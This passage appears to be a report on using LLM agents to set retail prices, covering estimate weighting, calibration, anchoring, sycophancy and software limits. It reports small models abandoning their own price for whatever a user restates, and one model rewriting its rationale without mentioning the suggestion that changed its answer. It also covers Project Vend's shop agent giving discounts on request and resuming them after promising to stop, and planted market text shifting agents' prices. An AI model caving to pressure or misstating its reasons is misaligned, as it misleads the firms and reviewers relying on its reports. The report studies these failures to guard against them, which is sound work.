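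An agent that has seen $120 may therefore report $141 when it would otherwise have estimated $150. If the firm then applies the 0.69 weight, it pulls the estimate toward $120 a second time and charges about $135. The firm can avoid this by asking for the agent's estimate before revealing the anchor. If it shows the anchor first, it should calculate the weight from past estimates that the agent made after seeing the anchor.

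### Combining an LLM with a strong baseline

Researchers have not published weights of this kind for retail prices, but they have estimated them for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price can therefore be read as the probability of the event. Researchers score forecasts by their average squared error, called the Brier score. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

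*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news and combines several LLM forecasts. On a set of heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower is better. A blend with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, though the 95% interval for that weight was wide, from 0.12 to 0.47. On a second set, where the market price was less accurate than the system, the best weight on the system was 0.87, and the blend did slightly worse than the system alone.

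Showing the system the market price also helped, improving its score on the second set from 0.085 to 0.075. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) similarly found that an LLM was better at forecasting which words executives would use on earnings calls when it treated the market's probability as a baseline to assess. Blending the result with the market price improved the forecasts further. Hiding the anchor can therefore also make forecasts less accurate.

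*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a more recent test, found no gain from blending. It recorded what search services returned while 150 questions were still open, then gave that evidence to several models. At the last check before each event, the market scored 0.176 and the best of the four models in the main comparison scored 0.217. Even a blend weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone.

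Most of the shortfall came from information the models never received. Where the models trailed the market badly, an LLM judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000, while traders were almost certain that sales would pass 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Switching the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four models. A firm that changes its agent's search tool should therefore measure the agent's error again, even if the language model stays the same.

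An agent can probably improve on a statistical model's price for a shop more easily than on the price in a busy market, because the shop has no traders correcting its price when news breaks. But that depends on the agent finding the news.

### Where the error figures come from

The firm has to estimate *A* and *C* from past cases, separately for each type of event, such as rival stock-outs or public holidays. In the second worked case, "never seen" means that the statistical model has no data on such events. The firm still needs records of them, or it has no basis for the $30.

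For each past case it needs the anchor, the agent's estimate and the price that would have been best. The best price is hard to know because the firm sees only how much it sold at the price it charged. Suppose it charged $120 during an earlier stock-out and sold 120 units instead of the usual 80. If the stock-out added 40 customers at every price, demand was 240 − *p*, the best price was $140 and the anchor was $20 too low.

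The same sales fit other explanations. If the new customers had no alternative and cared less about price, demand might have been 180 − 0.5*p*, and the best price would have been $200. If they were bargain hunters, demand might have been 360 − 2*p*, and the best price would have been $110. So sales at a single price may not show whether the firm should have charged more or less. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (Wang, Talluri and Li, 2021) uses a demand model in which circumstances can change both the level of demand and customers' sensitivity to price. To estimate both, a firm needs past stock-outs in which it charged different prices.

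Chance also inflates the figures. If weekly sales vary by about 20 units by chance, the inferred best price varies by $10, and a perfect anchor would appear to have a typical error of $10. The firm should subtract this variation. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) makes the same kind of correction when comparing LLM forecasts with the results of economic studies, most of them randomised trials. Where the data allowed it, the correction cut the measured squared error of GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, by almost 40%.

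Having few past cases also makes the weight unreliable. With five past stock-outs, an estimate of *A* could easily be 60% too high or too low. A true value of 900 might be estimated as 330 or 1,470, which would put the weight at 0.45 or 0.79 and the price at $134 or $144. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) warns that, in small samples, errors in the weights can cancel the benefit of combining estimates.

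A common remedy is to give every forecast the same weight. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025), which combines 16 models, describes this approach as simple but often very hard to beat. But equal weighting suits forecasters of similar quality, and an anchor and an agent may differ greatly in quality. On the ordinary day, a weight of 0.5 raises the expected loss from $100 to $125. In the unusual situation, the expected loss is $325, not much worse than the ideal $277. Until a firm has more cases, it could reasonably use a weight of zero on ordinary days and 0.5 for confirmed events of a type it has records of.

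### Why the agent's stated confidence can't replace past errors

It would be easier to ask the agent how sure it is. Suppose it gives a 90% range of $117 to $183 around its estimate of $150. If the range is accurate and the errors follow a bell curve, the typical error is $20.

Models often give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models a news search tool and asked for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The best model's ranges contained the true figure 79.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. If the pricing agent's 90% ranges contain the true figure only 75% of the time, its typical error is about $29 instead of $20. The correct weight on its estimate in the unusual situation then falls from 0.69 to 0.52, and the price falls from $141 to about $136.

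Overconfidence also tends to be worst on hard questions, and how to set a price in an unusual situation is likely to be one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that newer ones have since replaced. Across all tasks, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they were 34.2% confident, but the true chance of success was 9.6%. For the models built for step-by-step reasoning, confidence matched results much more closely over the lifespan test as a whole, with average confidence of 53.5% and a score of 54.2%.

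Newer models can be well calibrated on some tasks. Vivalt asked six models for 80% ranges, and for five of them the ranges contained the reported result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.1, the oldest OpenAI model she tested, was 65.3%. But in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform, and most of their ranges missed despite being 8 to 27 times wider than the algorithms' true confidence intervals. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, and none of these tests involved retail prices.

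The confidence scores in Trip.com's forecasting agent are ratings of the evidence for a revision, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such revisions have turned out right.

If a model gives similar answers to repeated requests, that doesn't show the answers are accurate. When Vivalt reran identical requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts moved by an average of 0.011 standard deviations, while its average error was 0.098. An agent that answers $149, $150 and $151 is consistent, but all three answers could be $20 too high. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking models to attach weights to several estimates in one reply raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

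Stated ranges still contain some information, since wider ranges tended to go with larger errors in both Vivalt's study and Qin and Andriushchenko's. A firm can use the ranges if it corrects them against past results. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) did this for small models whose 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time, and the correction raised this to 99%.

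To apply the method to prices, the firm measures how far the best price in each past case lay outside the agent's range, counting the distance as negative if the price lay inside. It then sorts these distances from smallest to largest. With 19 cases and a 90% target, it takes the 18th. If that distance is $15, the firm widens every new range by $15 at each end, so $117 to $183 becomes $102 to $198.

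Correcting a 90% range this way requires at least nine past cases. It also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, so ranges corrected using data from public holidays are not guaranteed to hold for a product recall.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the anchor is right on average, but during a stock-out it probably isn't. Suppose the best price in past stock-outs averaged $20 above the anchor, with individual cases scattered by about $22 around that average. Together these produce the $30 typical error in the worked case. Adding the $20 to the anchor raises it to $140 and reduces the expected loss from $900 to $500 without any LLM estimate. Weighing the agent's $150 against the corrected anchor gives a price of about $146 and an expected loss of $222, compared with $277 when the anchor is uncorrected. The agent's estimate also needs to be corrected for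 its own average error.

The squared-loss rule does not hold when stock is limited. If demand is normal but the firm has only 50 units to sell this week, the best price is $150, at which customers buy exactly 50. Charging $140 sells the same 50 units for $10 less each and loses $500. Charging $160 leaves ten units unsold and loses $700, even if the unsold units keep their full $40 value. The squared-loss rule would estimate a loss of $100 for either mistake. *Forecast combinations* notes that the best weights depend strongly on how lopsided the losses are, so a firm short of stock should compare the expected profit of each candidate price directly.

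The formula also treats each week separately, but customers may remember what they paid. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024) models demand that falls when the price is above a reference price and rises when it is below. If customers base that reference on past prices, a week mistakenly priced at $100 makes the usual $120 look like an increase, and the firm keeps losing sales after the override ends.

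## How an agent is led to a wrong price

The weighting formula assumes that the agent's estimate is above the best price about as often as below it. But some errors tend to push the price in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many decisions. For example, a number in the prompt can pull the estimate towards it, or the agent can abandon its estimate when a user objects. The agent can also act on an unchecked claim, adjust for an event that the statistical model already includes, or give a discount to anyone who asks. Hard limits in ordinary software cap the damage, but a wrong price can still fall within them.

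Experiments have measured the first two failures in some detail. There is less evidence on the others, and most of it comes from arithmetic and one small shop.

### How a suggested price pulls the estimate

*Anchoring* is the influence of a previously seen number on a later estimate, whether or not the number is informative. An LLM builds its answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and a number earlier in the prompt changes those probabilities. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured this in six small, older models with questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. The prompt first mentioned either a low or a high number. The high number usually raised the expected answer, though the size of the effect varied widely between models.

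Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested the effect on prices by collecting more than 350,000 recommendations for a single T-shirt from two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompt cast each model as a senior pricing strategist and described a premium cotton T-shirt that had not yet gone on sale. The shirt cost $12 to make, the brand wanted a gross margin of at least 50% to 60%, and comparable premium shirts sold for $40 to $95. Without any suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

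The researchers then added a sentence such as "A previous analysis suggested $78 to be the right price." They used eight suggested prices, from $10, which is below cost, to an absurd $1,000. The High suggestion was about 20% above each model's usual price, or $78 for Claude and $70 for GPT. They attributed the price to one of seven sources: an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, another LLM or the unnamed "previous analysis". They never included a reason for the price. The sentence came before the model's first answer in some runs and after it in others.

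When the "previous analysis" suggested the High price before the first answer, Claude's average price rose by $8.53, about 60% of the $14.29 gap between its usual price and the suggestion. GPT's rose by $12.31, or 94% of its $13.03 gap. The table shows the same calculation for the other suggestions from this source, except the eighth level, which matched each model's usual price.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude's average | Share of gap closed | GPT's average | Share of gap closed |
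|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $63.71 | – | $56.97 | – |
| $10 / $10 | $63.04 | 1% | $51.20 | 12% |
| $30 / $26 | $57.61 | 18% | $48.17 | 28% |
| $52 / $47 | $57.13 | 56% | $50.83 | 62% |
| $78 / $70 | $72.25 | 60% | $69.28 | 94% |
| $100 / $90 | $71.32 | 21% | $78.09 | 64% |
| $160 / $160 | $69.29 | 6% | $66.66 | 9% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | $64.46 | under 1% | $62.01 | under 1% |

Both models gave less weight to suggestions that were far from their own price. Claude's price was no higher when the suggestion was $100 than when it was $78, and suggestions of $10 and $1,000 barely changed it. GPT responded to both extremes, and the $1,000 suggestion raised its average price by about $5. This is a clear case of anchoring, because $1,000 is no useful guide to the price of a T-shirt.

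It is harder to judge whether the models were wrong to move towards the $78 suggestion, because moving towards a good analysis is sensible. The weight a model gives to the suggestion is the share of the gap that it closes. The formula in the previous section sets such a weight from past errors, but here the models had no information about the analysis, not even who had done it, and still gave it more than half the weight.

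The same pull may affect the agent in the previous section, which would estimate $150 on its own but sees the $120 anchor, 20% lower. If an established product behaves like the T-shirt, the shares for the $52 and $47 suggestions would lower the agent's estimate to about $133 for Claude and $132 for GPT. Both are below the $141 that the formula gave with the error figures for the unusual situation. So anchoring can also keep an agent too close to the model's price, and an agent that always stays near that price is not necessarily careful.

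The source of the suggestion clearly affected Claude's price. The $78 suggestion closed 36% of the gap when it came from an intern and 59% when it came from McKinsey. For GPT, it closed between 82% and 94% of the gap, whoever made it. When an intern suggested $58, which was already GPT's usual price, GPT's average price rose to $63.04, a result that fits neither anchoring nor respect for authority.

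When an agent anchors on a number in the prompt, its log shows prices between that number and its usual estimate. The log could look the same if the number was informative. To tell the difference, someone has to change the number, keep every fact the same, and see whether the price moves.

### How one objection can replace the price

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what a user says or seems to want. The second half of the T-shirt experiment comes closer to testing this. The model first gave its own price. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and restated a suggested price with its source.

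One such challenge led Claude to adopt the High price exactly in 97.5% of conversations. GPT did so in 32.1%. These are the average prices across all seven sources:

| | No suggestion | High price suggested before the first answer | High price suggested in one challenge afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude (High = $78) | $63.71 | $70.13 | $77.73 |
| GPT (High = $70) | $56.97 | $68.39 | $60.82 |

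Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models more than the same suggestion made at the start. For GPT, this is true only of the share of answers that exactly matched the suggested price, which was 7.0% when the suggestion came first and 32.1% after a challenge. GPT's average price moved less after a challenge, by about $4 instead of $11. When the suggestion came first, most of GPT's answers were within $2 of the suggested $70 but didn't match it. When challenged, GPT usually stayed closer to the price it had already given.

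The two models therefore need different handling. Asking for the agent's estimate before revealing the anchor, as the previous section suggested, helps with either model if software, rather than the agent, saves that estimate and weighs it against the anchor. If the firm instead presents the anchor as a challenge and asks the agent to reconsider, a model like Claude Haiku may repeat the anchor, and the firm then loses the independent estimate.

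At the High price, after a challenge, Claude adopted $78 in 94.8% of conversations when an intern suggested it and in 99.8% when McKinsey did. GPT's rates were 15.2% and 67.0%. A model weighing evidence would trust some sources more than others, so Claude's deference to the intern looks much more like sycophancy than a judgment about who was right.

Claude also rewrote its reasons when it changed its price. In one conversation it recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for premium basics. The user asked whether it was sure and mentioned that an intern had suggested $160. Claude changed its answer to $160 and explained that the cotton, the certification and the two-year guarantee placed the shirt among luxury brands, with a gross margin of 92.5%. Those product details were already in the brief when Claude recommended $48. Claude did not mention the intern in its new explanation, so a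 reviewer who read only the final answer would see a coherent case for a luxury price.

Claude resisted absurdly low prices far better than absurdly high ones. After up to five challenges, it had accepted $10 in 13.0% of conversations and $160 in 83.4%. When it resisted the first challenge, it was still refusing after four more in 87% of conversations at $10 and 19% at $160. It accepted the less extreme prices of $30 and $100 in more than 99% of conversations each. GPT never accepted $10 and almost never accepted $160.

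The likely reason is that the brief states the shirt's cost, $12, so a simple subtraction shows that a price of $10 loses money. Nothing in the brief rules out $160 so directly. Cohen and Hage-Youssef treat the two prices as equally indefensible, but their brief lists luxury T-shirts at $100 to $180, which gave Claude a ready argument for $160. Claude never accepted $1,000, which is far outside every range in the brief. If this explanation is right, a firm that gives its agent only the unit cost protects it only against prices below cost. It would also be useful to give the agent the highest price at which the product has sold well.

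Averages can hide this failure. After a challenge with a very high price, Claude's answers fell into two groups, one exactly at the suggested price and the other within $2 of its original answer, with few in between. An average of $89 for the T-shirt could therefore come from conversations in which hardly anyone received a price near $89. The failure is clearest in the individual record, where the price changes from one message to the next to exactly the number the user typed, without any new facts.

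This experiment has several limits. Both models are small, and larger ones may be less easily swayed, although a firm that prices thousands of products a night has good reason to use a small, cheap model. The only product was a T-shirt with no sales history, so the models had no statistical price based on data. Nobody knows the T-shirt's best price, so a move towards a suggestion wasn't necessarily a mistake. Every challenge also restated a price, so the results don't show what "Are you sure?" would do alone. The researchers dropped a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, because its answers were unreliable. It had shown little sensitivity to either the suggested price or its source, so the two remaining models may make the effect look more general than it is.

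Giving the models less information didn't make them more resistant to suggested prices. When the researchers removed the target margin and the cost of winning a customer from the brief, the share of Claude's prices that exactly matched a High suggestion made at the start rose from 14.8% to 27.2%. GPT's share fell slightly, from 7.0% to 5.7%.

### Whether reasoning or repeated estimates reduce the pull

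An obvious remedy for anchoring is to use a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. Some questions first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Others first mentioned an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. A question counted as anchored if the number shifted the answers by a statistically significant and fairly large amount.

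By that measure, the two reasoning models were anchored on 22% and 25% of questions. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, was anchored on 27.3%, and the smallest models on around 60%. The reasoning models did only slightly better than GPT-4o, and they differed from it in many other ways.

When Huang and colleagues told two small, ordinary models to think carefully and cautiously, the share of anchored questions rose from 34.7% to 36.8% in one and from 40.0% to 43.0% in the other. Giving the models a second turn to improve their answer raised the share more, to 38.4% and 48.0%. A two-step method, in which the model first set out a standard for its answer and then rethought it, cut the share to 24.7% in the first model but had no effect in the second.

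*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies bargaining, which is closer to what a pricing agent does. An LLM seller and an LLM buyer bargained over 161 items from real online listings. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. The buyer's score was 1 at its own target price and 0 at the highest price it should accept.

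| Buyer | Fall in score after a high opening offer | Fall when the buyer had a warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

If a seller hopes to let an apartment for $2,550 and a buyer hopes to get it for $1,530, a fall of 0.40 is about $286. Reasoning alone helped QwQ, which is built from Qwen2.5, but not o1. With a warning about the seller's tactic, both reasoning models did better than their counterparts, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. As a buyer, o1 also paid less than GPT-4o in every condition, so it was the better negotiator even where the high opening offer hurt both models equally.

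The buyers' reported satisfaction was a poor guide to how good a price they had got. Takenami and colleagues compared 50 negotiations between GPT-4o agents with and without the high opening offer. In 32 of them, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high offer even though the agreed price was higher, probably because it had bargained the seller down from a worse starting point. A pricing agent that describes a deal as a success may also be judging the price against a misleading starting point.

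Another remedy is to ask for several estimates and average them. Jhang gave models a random number before a factual question and measured how far their answers followed it, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means fully in proportion. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one cut this anchoring effect from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 in the larger gpt-oss-120b. These are descriptive averages rather than confirmed results, but they give no reason to expect the method to help a model that is already hardly anchored.

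Jhang also tested two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found little anchoring on random numbers when they gave a single estimate. That is encouraging, but GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have known many of the answers already, so it would not have needed a hint. The result may not carry over to pricing, because a model can know the height of a mountain but not the best price of a new T-shirt. Jhang cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the number.

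The studies disagree partly because they test different kinds of numbers. A slot machine result deserves no weight, a seller's offer deserves a little, and a previous analysis may deserve a lot. Reasoning seems to help most when the model also has some indication that the number is suspect, which a pricing agent often lacks. It is safer to keep a number out of the prompt unless the agent needs it. For example, a customer's target price adds nothing to an estimate of what the whole market will pay.

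### Acting on a claim nobody has checked

An LLM receives a customer's message and the firm's own sales figures as text in the same prompt. Nothing in that text guarantees that the model will treat the sales figures as records and the message as an unverified claim. If the message says that a rival now charges $100, the agent may reason soundly from that figure to a price cut, even though nobody has confirmed it.

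The T-shirt results suggest that a vague source can be as persuasive as a named one. At the High price, before the first answer, the "previous analysis" moved Claude by $8.53 and McKinsey moved it by $8.46. After one challenge with a price of $100, Claude adopted that price in 89.6% of conversations when it came from the previous analysis and in 79.3% when it came from McKinsey. A reviewer could ask McKinsey for its report, but the previous analysis had no author, date or method, and Claude could not check whether it existed.

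An agent that keeps notes may reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose it wrongly prices the $120 product at $132 one week and stores the figure with a line about strong demand. The next week it reads the note as a previous analysis. If the note pulls the new estimate upwards, the agent has used its first mistake as evidence for a second. Cohen and Hage-Youssef didn't test such a loop, but a firm can prevent it by storing what happened to sales alongside every past price, and by marking which notes record results and which only opinions.

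A true claim can also mislead. The rival's $100 price may exclude delivery, apply only to new customers or be for last year's version of the product. The agent therefore needs to check both that the price exists and that it is for the same product on the same terms.

Some false claims are deliberate. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) found in simulated markets that planted market text can shift the prices LLM agents set.

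An agent can set a wrong price by accepting claims from people who benefit from the change. The sign of this failure is a rationale that cites what someone said without linking to a record that a second person could open. The failure is easiest to see when an audit groups overrides by the source of each fact. If nearly all the overrides based on customers' messages lower the price, the agent is probably accepting such claims.

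### Counting one event twice

The agent that added $15 for Christmas to a price that already allowed for the gift season made this mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the statistical anchor is a single number that doesn't show which events the model has already included.

A model can have holiday dates among its inputs and still underestimate a holiday's effect. In the Trip.com study, the forecast that included those dates still allowed far too little for the Spring Festival. The agent needs to adjust the price by only the part of the event's effect that the model has left out. Suppose past Decembers show that the best price rises by $25, and the anchor for December is already $15 higher than it would be without the season. The agent should then add $10. Adding the full $25 would make the price $15 too high, and adding nothing would leave it $10 too low.

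The firm can find the included part by running the statistical model twice, once with the event switched on and once with it switched off. If the model has no such switch, the anchor for the weeks on either side of the event gives a rough comparison, provided that nothing else changed.

The agent can also count an event twice in its own adjustments to the statistical model's price. When a rival sells out, the agent may read about it on the rival's page, in messages from customers who couldn't buy there, and in a report of extra visitors to the firm's own site. The agent may treat these as separate reasons to raise the price, even though they describe the same group of customers. If the stock-out justifies an increase of $20 and the agent adds another $10 for the extra visitors, the price is $10 too high.

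When an agent double counts an event, its prices on the days of the event are too high when it has raised the model's price and too low when it has lowered that price. The model's unadjusted price is more accurate on those days, and the pattern doesn't appear on other days. If the agent were merely inaccurate, its prices would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low after either kind of adjustment.

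### Giving discounts to whoever asks

A discount is sometimes worth giving to a customer who asks. At $120, the invented product sells 80 units a week, and another 20 customers would buy at $100. If the agent offers $100 on request, the firm gains a margin of $60 from each of those 20 who asks, but loses $20 on each of the 80 who asks, because that customer would have paid the full price.

If all 20 customers who would otherwise leave ask for the discount, the firm gains $1,200 a week from them. Its total profit rises as long as fewer than 60 of the 80 full-price customers also ask. Profit rises by $400 if 40 of them ask, and falls by $400 if all 80 do, because the firm has then in effect cut its price to $100. The discount therefore raises profit if more than a quarter of the people who ask for it would otherwise have left. This calculation leaves out how customers feel about unequal prices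 and whether the law allows them.

The car dealers described earlier seem to have profited from negotiation because they could partly tell who would walk away. An agent that responds to the wording of a message has a much weaker signal, since a customer who would pay $120 can still write that the price is too high. Asking for a discount takes one message, and customers tell each other when it works, so the share of askers who would have paid full price will tend to grow. A discount policy that made money in its first week can therefore lose money a month later, even if the agent hasn't changed.

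Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that had this problem with real customers. For about a month, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging service. Staff talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away. When metal cubes became a craze among the staff, it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and sold some at a loss.

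The agent offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were almost all of its customers. A discount that nearly everyone gets can't separate the people who would have left without it from those who would have paid full price. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It gave in to the criticism as easily as it did to requests for discounts, and neither had a lasting effect on how it set prices.

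In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models, kept better records of costs and added a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, so a second LLM was a weak check on the first. Anthropic found that making the shop's agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price helped more.

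Project Vend was one shop with no comparison group, and many of its customers enjoyed seeing what they could get away with, so its losses are weak evidence of how much a normal retailer would lose. But they do show two signs of the failure that a retailer could look for: discounts that become more common while costs and demand stay the same, and reasons that refer to the customer's request instead of a change in the market.

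## Dividing the work and setting limits the agent cannot exceed

A firm can limit the damage an agent does when it accepts a false claim or gives in to a customer. The firm can choose which part of the pricing work the language model does, and have ordinary software check whatever the model returns.

Recent systems differ widely in how much they leave to the LLM. The table applies four designs to the $120 product on a day when a rival has sold out.

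| What the LLM decides | What it might return | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| The price | $140 | Set any price that the limits allow |
| A factor that multiplies another price | 1.17 | Distort every price until the next update |
| Which coded rule applies | "Rival out of stock: add $15" | Apply the wrong rule's price |
| The wording of a message | "We can offer this at $120" | Promise something the firm hasn't approved |

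### When the LLM sets the price

Alibaba's agent on Tao Factory has the most freedom of the four, since it chooses the discount itself. Much of its success came from training on the platform's data. When Ma and colleagues tested the same language model without that training, it raised total sales value by 4.89% over 14 days compared with the statistical model, while the trained agent raised it by 13.21%. With the untrained model, the share of products that met their targets for sales and return on investment fell by 2.98%. A system with no language model, which learned from sequences of past prices and results, raised sales value by 9.04%. So Alibaba could have had a good part of the gain without an LLM, although return on investment rose less with that system (3.46%) than with the trained agent (7.59%).

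An LLM with no statistical price to start from has a harder task. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LLMs in a simulated market with 24 customers. In each of about 79 rounds, the LLM chose a version of the product and a price for every customer, while three rule-based rivals made competing offers. The LLM received its own costs and each winning offer, but it had to infer what customers valued. Partway through, half the customers changed their preferences without notice.

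The most profitable seller, Claude Opus 4.6 at a very high effort setting, earned $2,976, or 32% of what a seller who knew every customer's preferences and every rival's offer could have earned. A simple statistical learner, which tried different offers and moved towards those that won, earned $1,426 and beat six of the 11 LLMs at their basic settings. The best LLMs adapted faster when preferences changed, winning as many customers as before within about 15 rounds, while the statistical learner needed about 30. This gives some support for using a statistical model to set the routine price and an LLM to notice changes, although several LLMs never recovered. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test.

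The simulation also shows that a price floor set at cost gives little protection against underpricing. No seller could bid below its own cost, yet GPT-5.4 at high effort gave up $5,058 in profit by charging too little on sales it won, compared with $1,570 by losing sales it could have made at a profit.

### When the LLM supplies a factor

In Miroshnichenko's system for holiday lets, the LLM supplies only a factor, based on reviews and location:

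price = market rate × LLM factor × daily factor

Ordinary software calculates the daily factor from how full the competing properties are, how soon the night is, and whether it is a single empty night between two bookings. For larger properties, it also uses how many of the property's own rooms are booked.

Suppose the market rate is $100 and the LLM's factor is 1.10. With the daily factor held between 0.82 and 1.22, the price can range from $90.20 to $134.20. But these limits don't correct a mistake in the LLM's factor. If the LLM returned 1.50, the price would range from $123 to $183 and be too high every night until the next monthly update. Miroshnichenko gives no range for the LLM's factor, so the person who approves each price has to catch the error.

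A firm that copies this design should limit the LLM's factor as well, and then the final price, because the factors multiply. Even an LLM factor between 0.9 and 1.1, combined with the daily factor, allows prices from 26% below the market rate to 34% above it. Because the LLM's factor changes only once a month, it can't reflect a rival's stock-out tonight, so the design suits lasting qualities such as a good location.

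### When the LLM chooses a coded rule

The tourism system that Zhang and colleagues describe stops the LLM from inventing a price. It turns each pricing policy into a tree of conditions, such as the season, the size of the group and the type of customer. Every path through the tree ends in exactly one price. An LLM drafts the tree from the policy document, and software then checks that the prices are plausible, the products exist in the catalogue and no two rules conflict. If a check fails, staff must correct the tree before it goes into use. When an order arrives, the LLM picks a path and the software calculates the total.

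On 2,598 product entries from one company's real orders, the system made no "fatal numeric error", meaning an invalid unit, a wrong total or a price with no approved rule behind it. But only 85.2% of its unit prices matched the company's records. In the other 384 cases, the software did correct arithmetic with the wrong price. Some of those orders lacked the fact that determined the price, such as a military ID, and in others the software had misread text in a screenshot. The test also excluded orders in which staff had to correct the list of items or choose a different policy tree, so accuracy across all orders was probably lower.

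For the $120 product, a firm could write a rule for each kind of event it has records of, such as adding $15 for a confirmed stock-out. The LLM would then decide only whether the event had happened, and a reviewer could check that decision by looking at one fact. A needless $15 increase costs $225 a week. The rules would not cover every event. If an actress wore the product on television, for example, the LLM could suggest a price and pass the decision to a person.

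### When the LLM only writes the messages

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a system that gives the LLM no control over the price. It is for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies (carriers) to move other firms' goods. The broker is the buyer, so its offer starts low and rises over up to ten rounds.

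A pricing model supplies a minimum, a target and a maximum rate for each load. In round *t*, a formula sets the offer:

offer = minimum + (*t*/10)^(1/*β*) × (target − minimum)

Here *β* is 3 divided by the percentage by which the target exceeds the minimum. If the minimum is $1,800 and the target is $1,818, the gap is 1%, *β* is 3 and the offer reaches about $1,814 by round five. If the target is $2,100 instead, *β* is 0.18 and the offer in round five is only $1,806. The broker therefore concedes more slowly when there is more to gain from haggling.

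The pricing model may change the target during a negotiation, for example when diesel prices jump. The formula alone could then produce an offer below the broker's last one, which carriers take as a sign of bad faith. To prevent this, the software continues from the last offer, or repeats it if it is already above the new target.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a 20-billion-parameter LLM that chose its own offers. They invented 15 loads for each of three widths of price range and tested every load against five types of scripted carrier, which made 225 negotiations. The target changed by 5% to 40% at a random point. The formula went through each negotiation once, and the LLM went through each ten times (2,250 runs) because its answers vary. The table shows how often each reached agreement.

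| Type of carrier | Formula | LLM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperative: lowers its price steadily | 100% | 97.6% |
| Deadline: gives way only in the last rounds | 100% | 97.1% |
| Tit-for-tat: matches the broker's concessions | 93.3% | about 60% |
| Anchoring: opens very high, drops once, then barely moves | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Hardliner: barely moves and may walk away early | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| All | 64.4% | 69.6% |

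The LLM's tit-for-tat figure is an inference from its overall rate. The overall difference between formula and LLM is not statistically significant.

For loads where the negotiation succeeded, the formula saved an average of 69.0% of the gap between the maximum and minimum rates, and the LLM saved 64.2%. This comparison favors the formula because it excludes failed negotiations, and the formula rarely reached agreement with the toughest carriers. If failed negotiations count as zero savings, the formula averaged 44.4% and the LLM 44.7%.

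The clearest difference was that the LLM withdrew 2.64 offers per negotiation and the formula withdrew none. But the researchers had deliberately not told the LLM to avoid withdrawing offers, so the figure doesn't measure how often it breaks a rule. A simple software check that rejected any offer lower than the last one would have prevented every withdrawal while still letting the LLM set the price. The loads and carriers were synthetic, and real carriers may bargain differently.

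The formula doesn't use the carrier's messages, so a carrier can't persuade the agent to raise its offer, but the price also can't reflect context such as a truthful report that a bridge has closed. This design suits a firm that wants a polite negotiator. The firm should also have software insert the price into each message and reject any message that contains a different figure.

### Six limits for the $120 product

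A firm can combine these designs by writing rules for events it has records of and letting the agent propose a price for the rest. The software should apply the same limits to the price in both cases.

| Limit | Setting for the $120 product | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | $90 | A very low price, whatever the reason |
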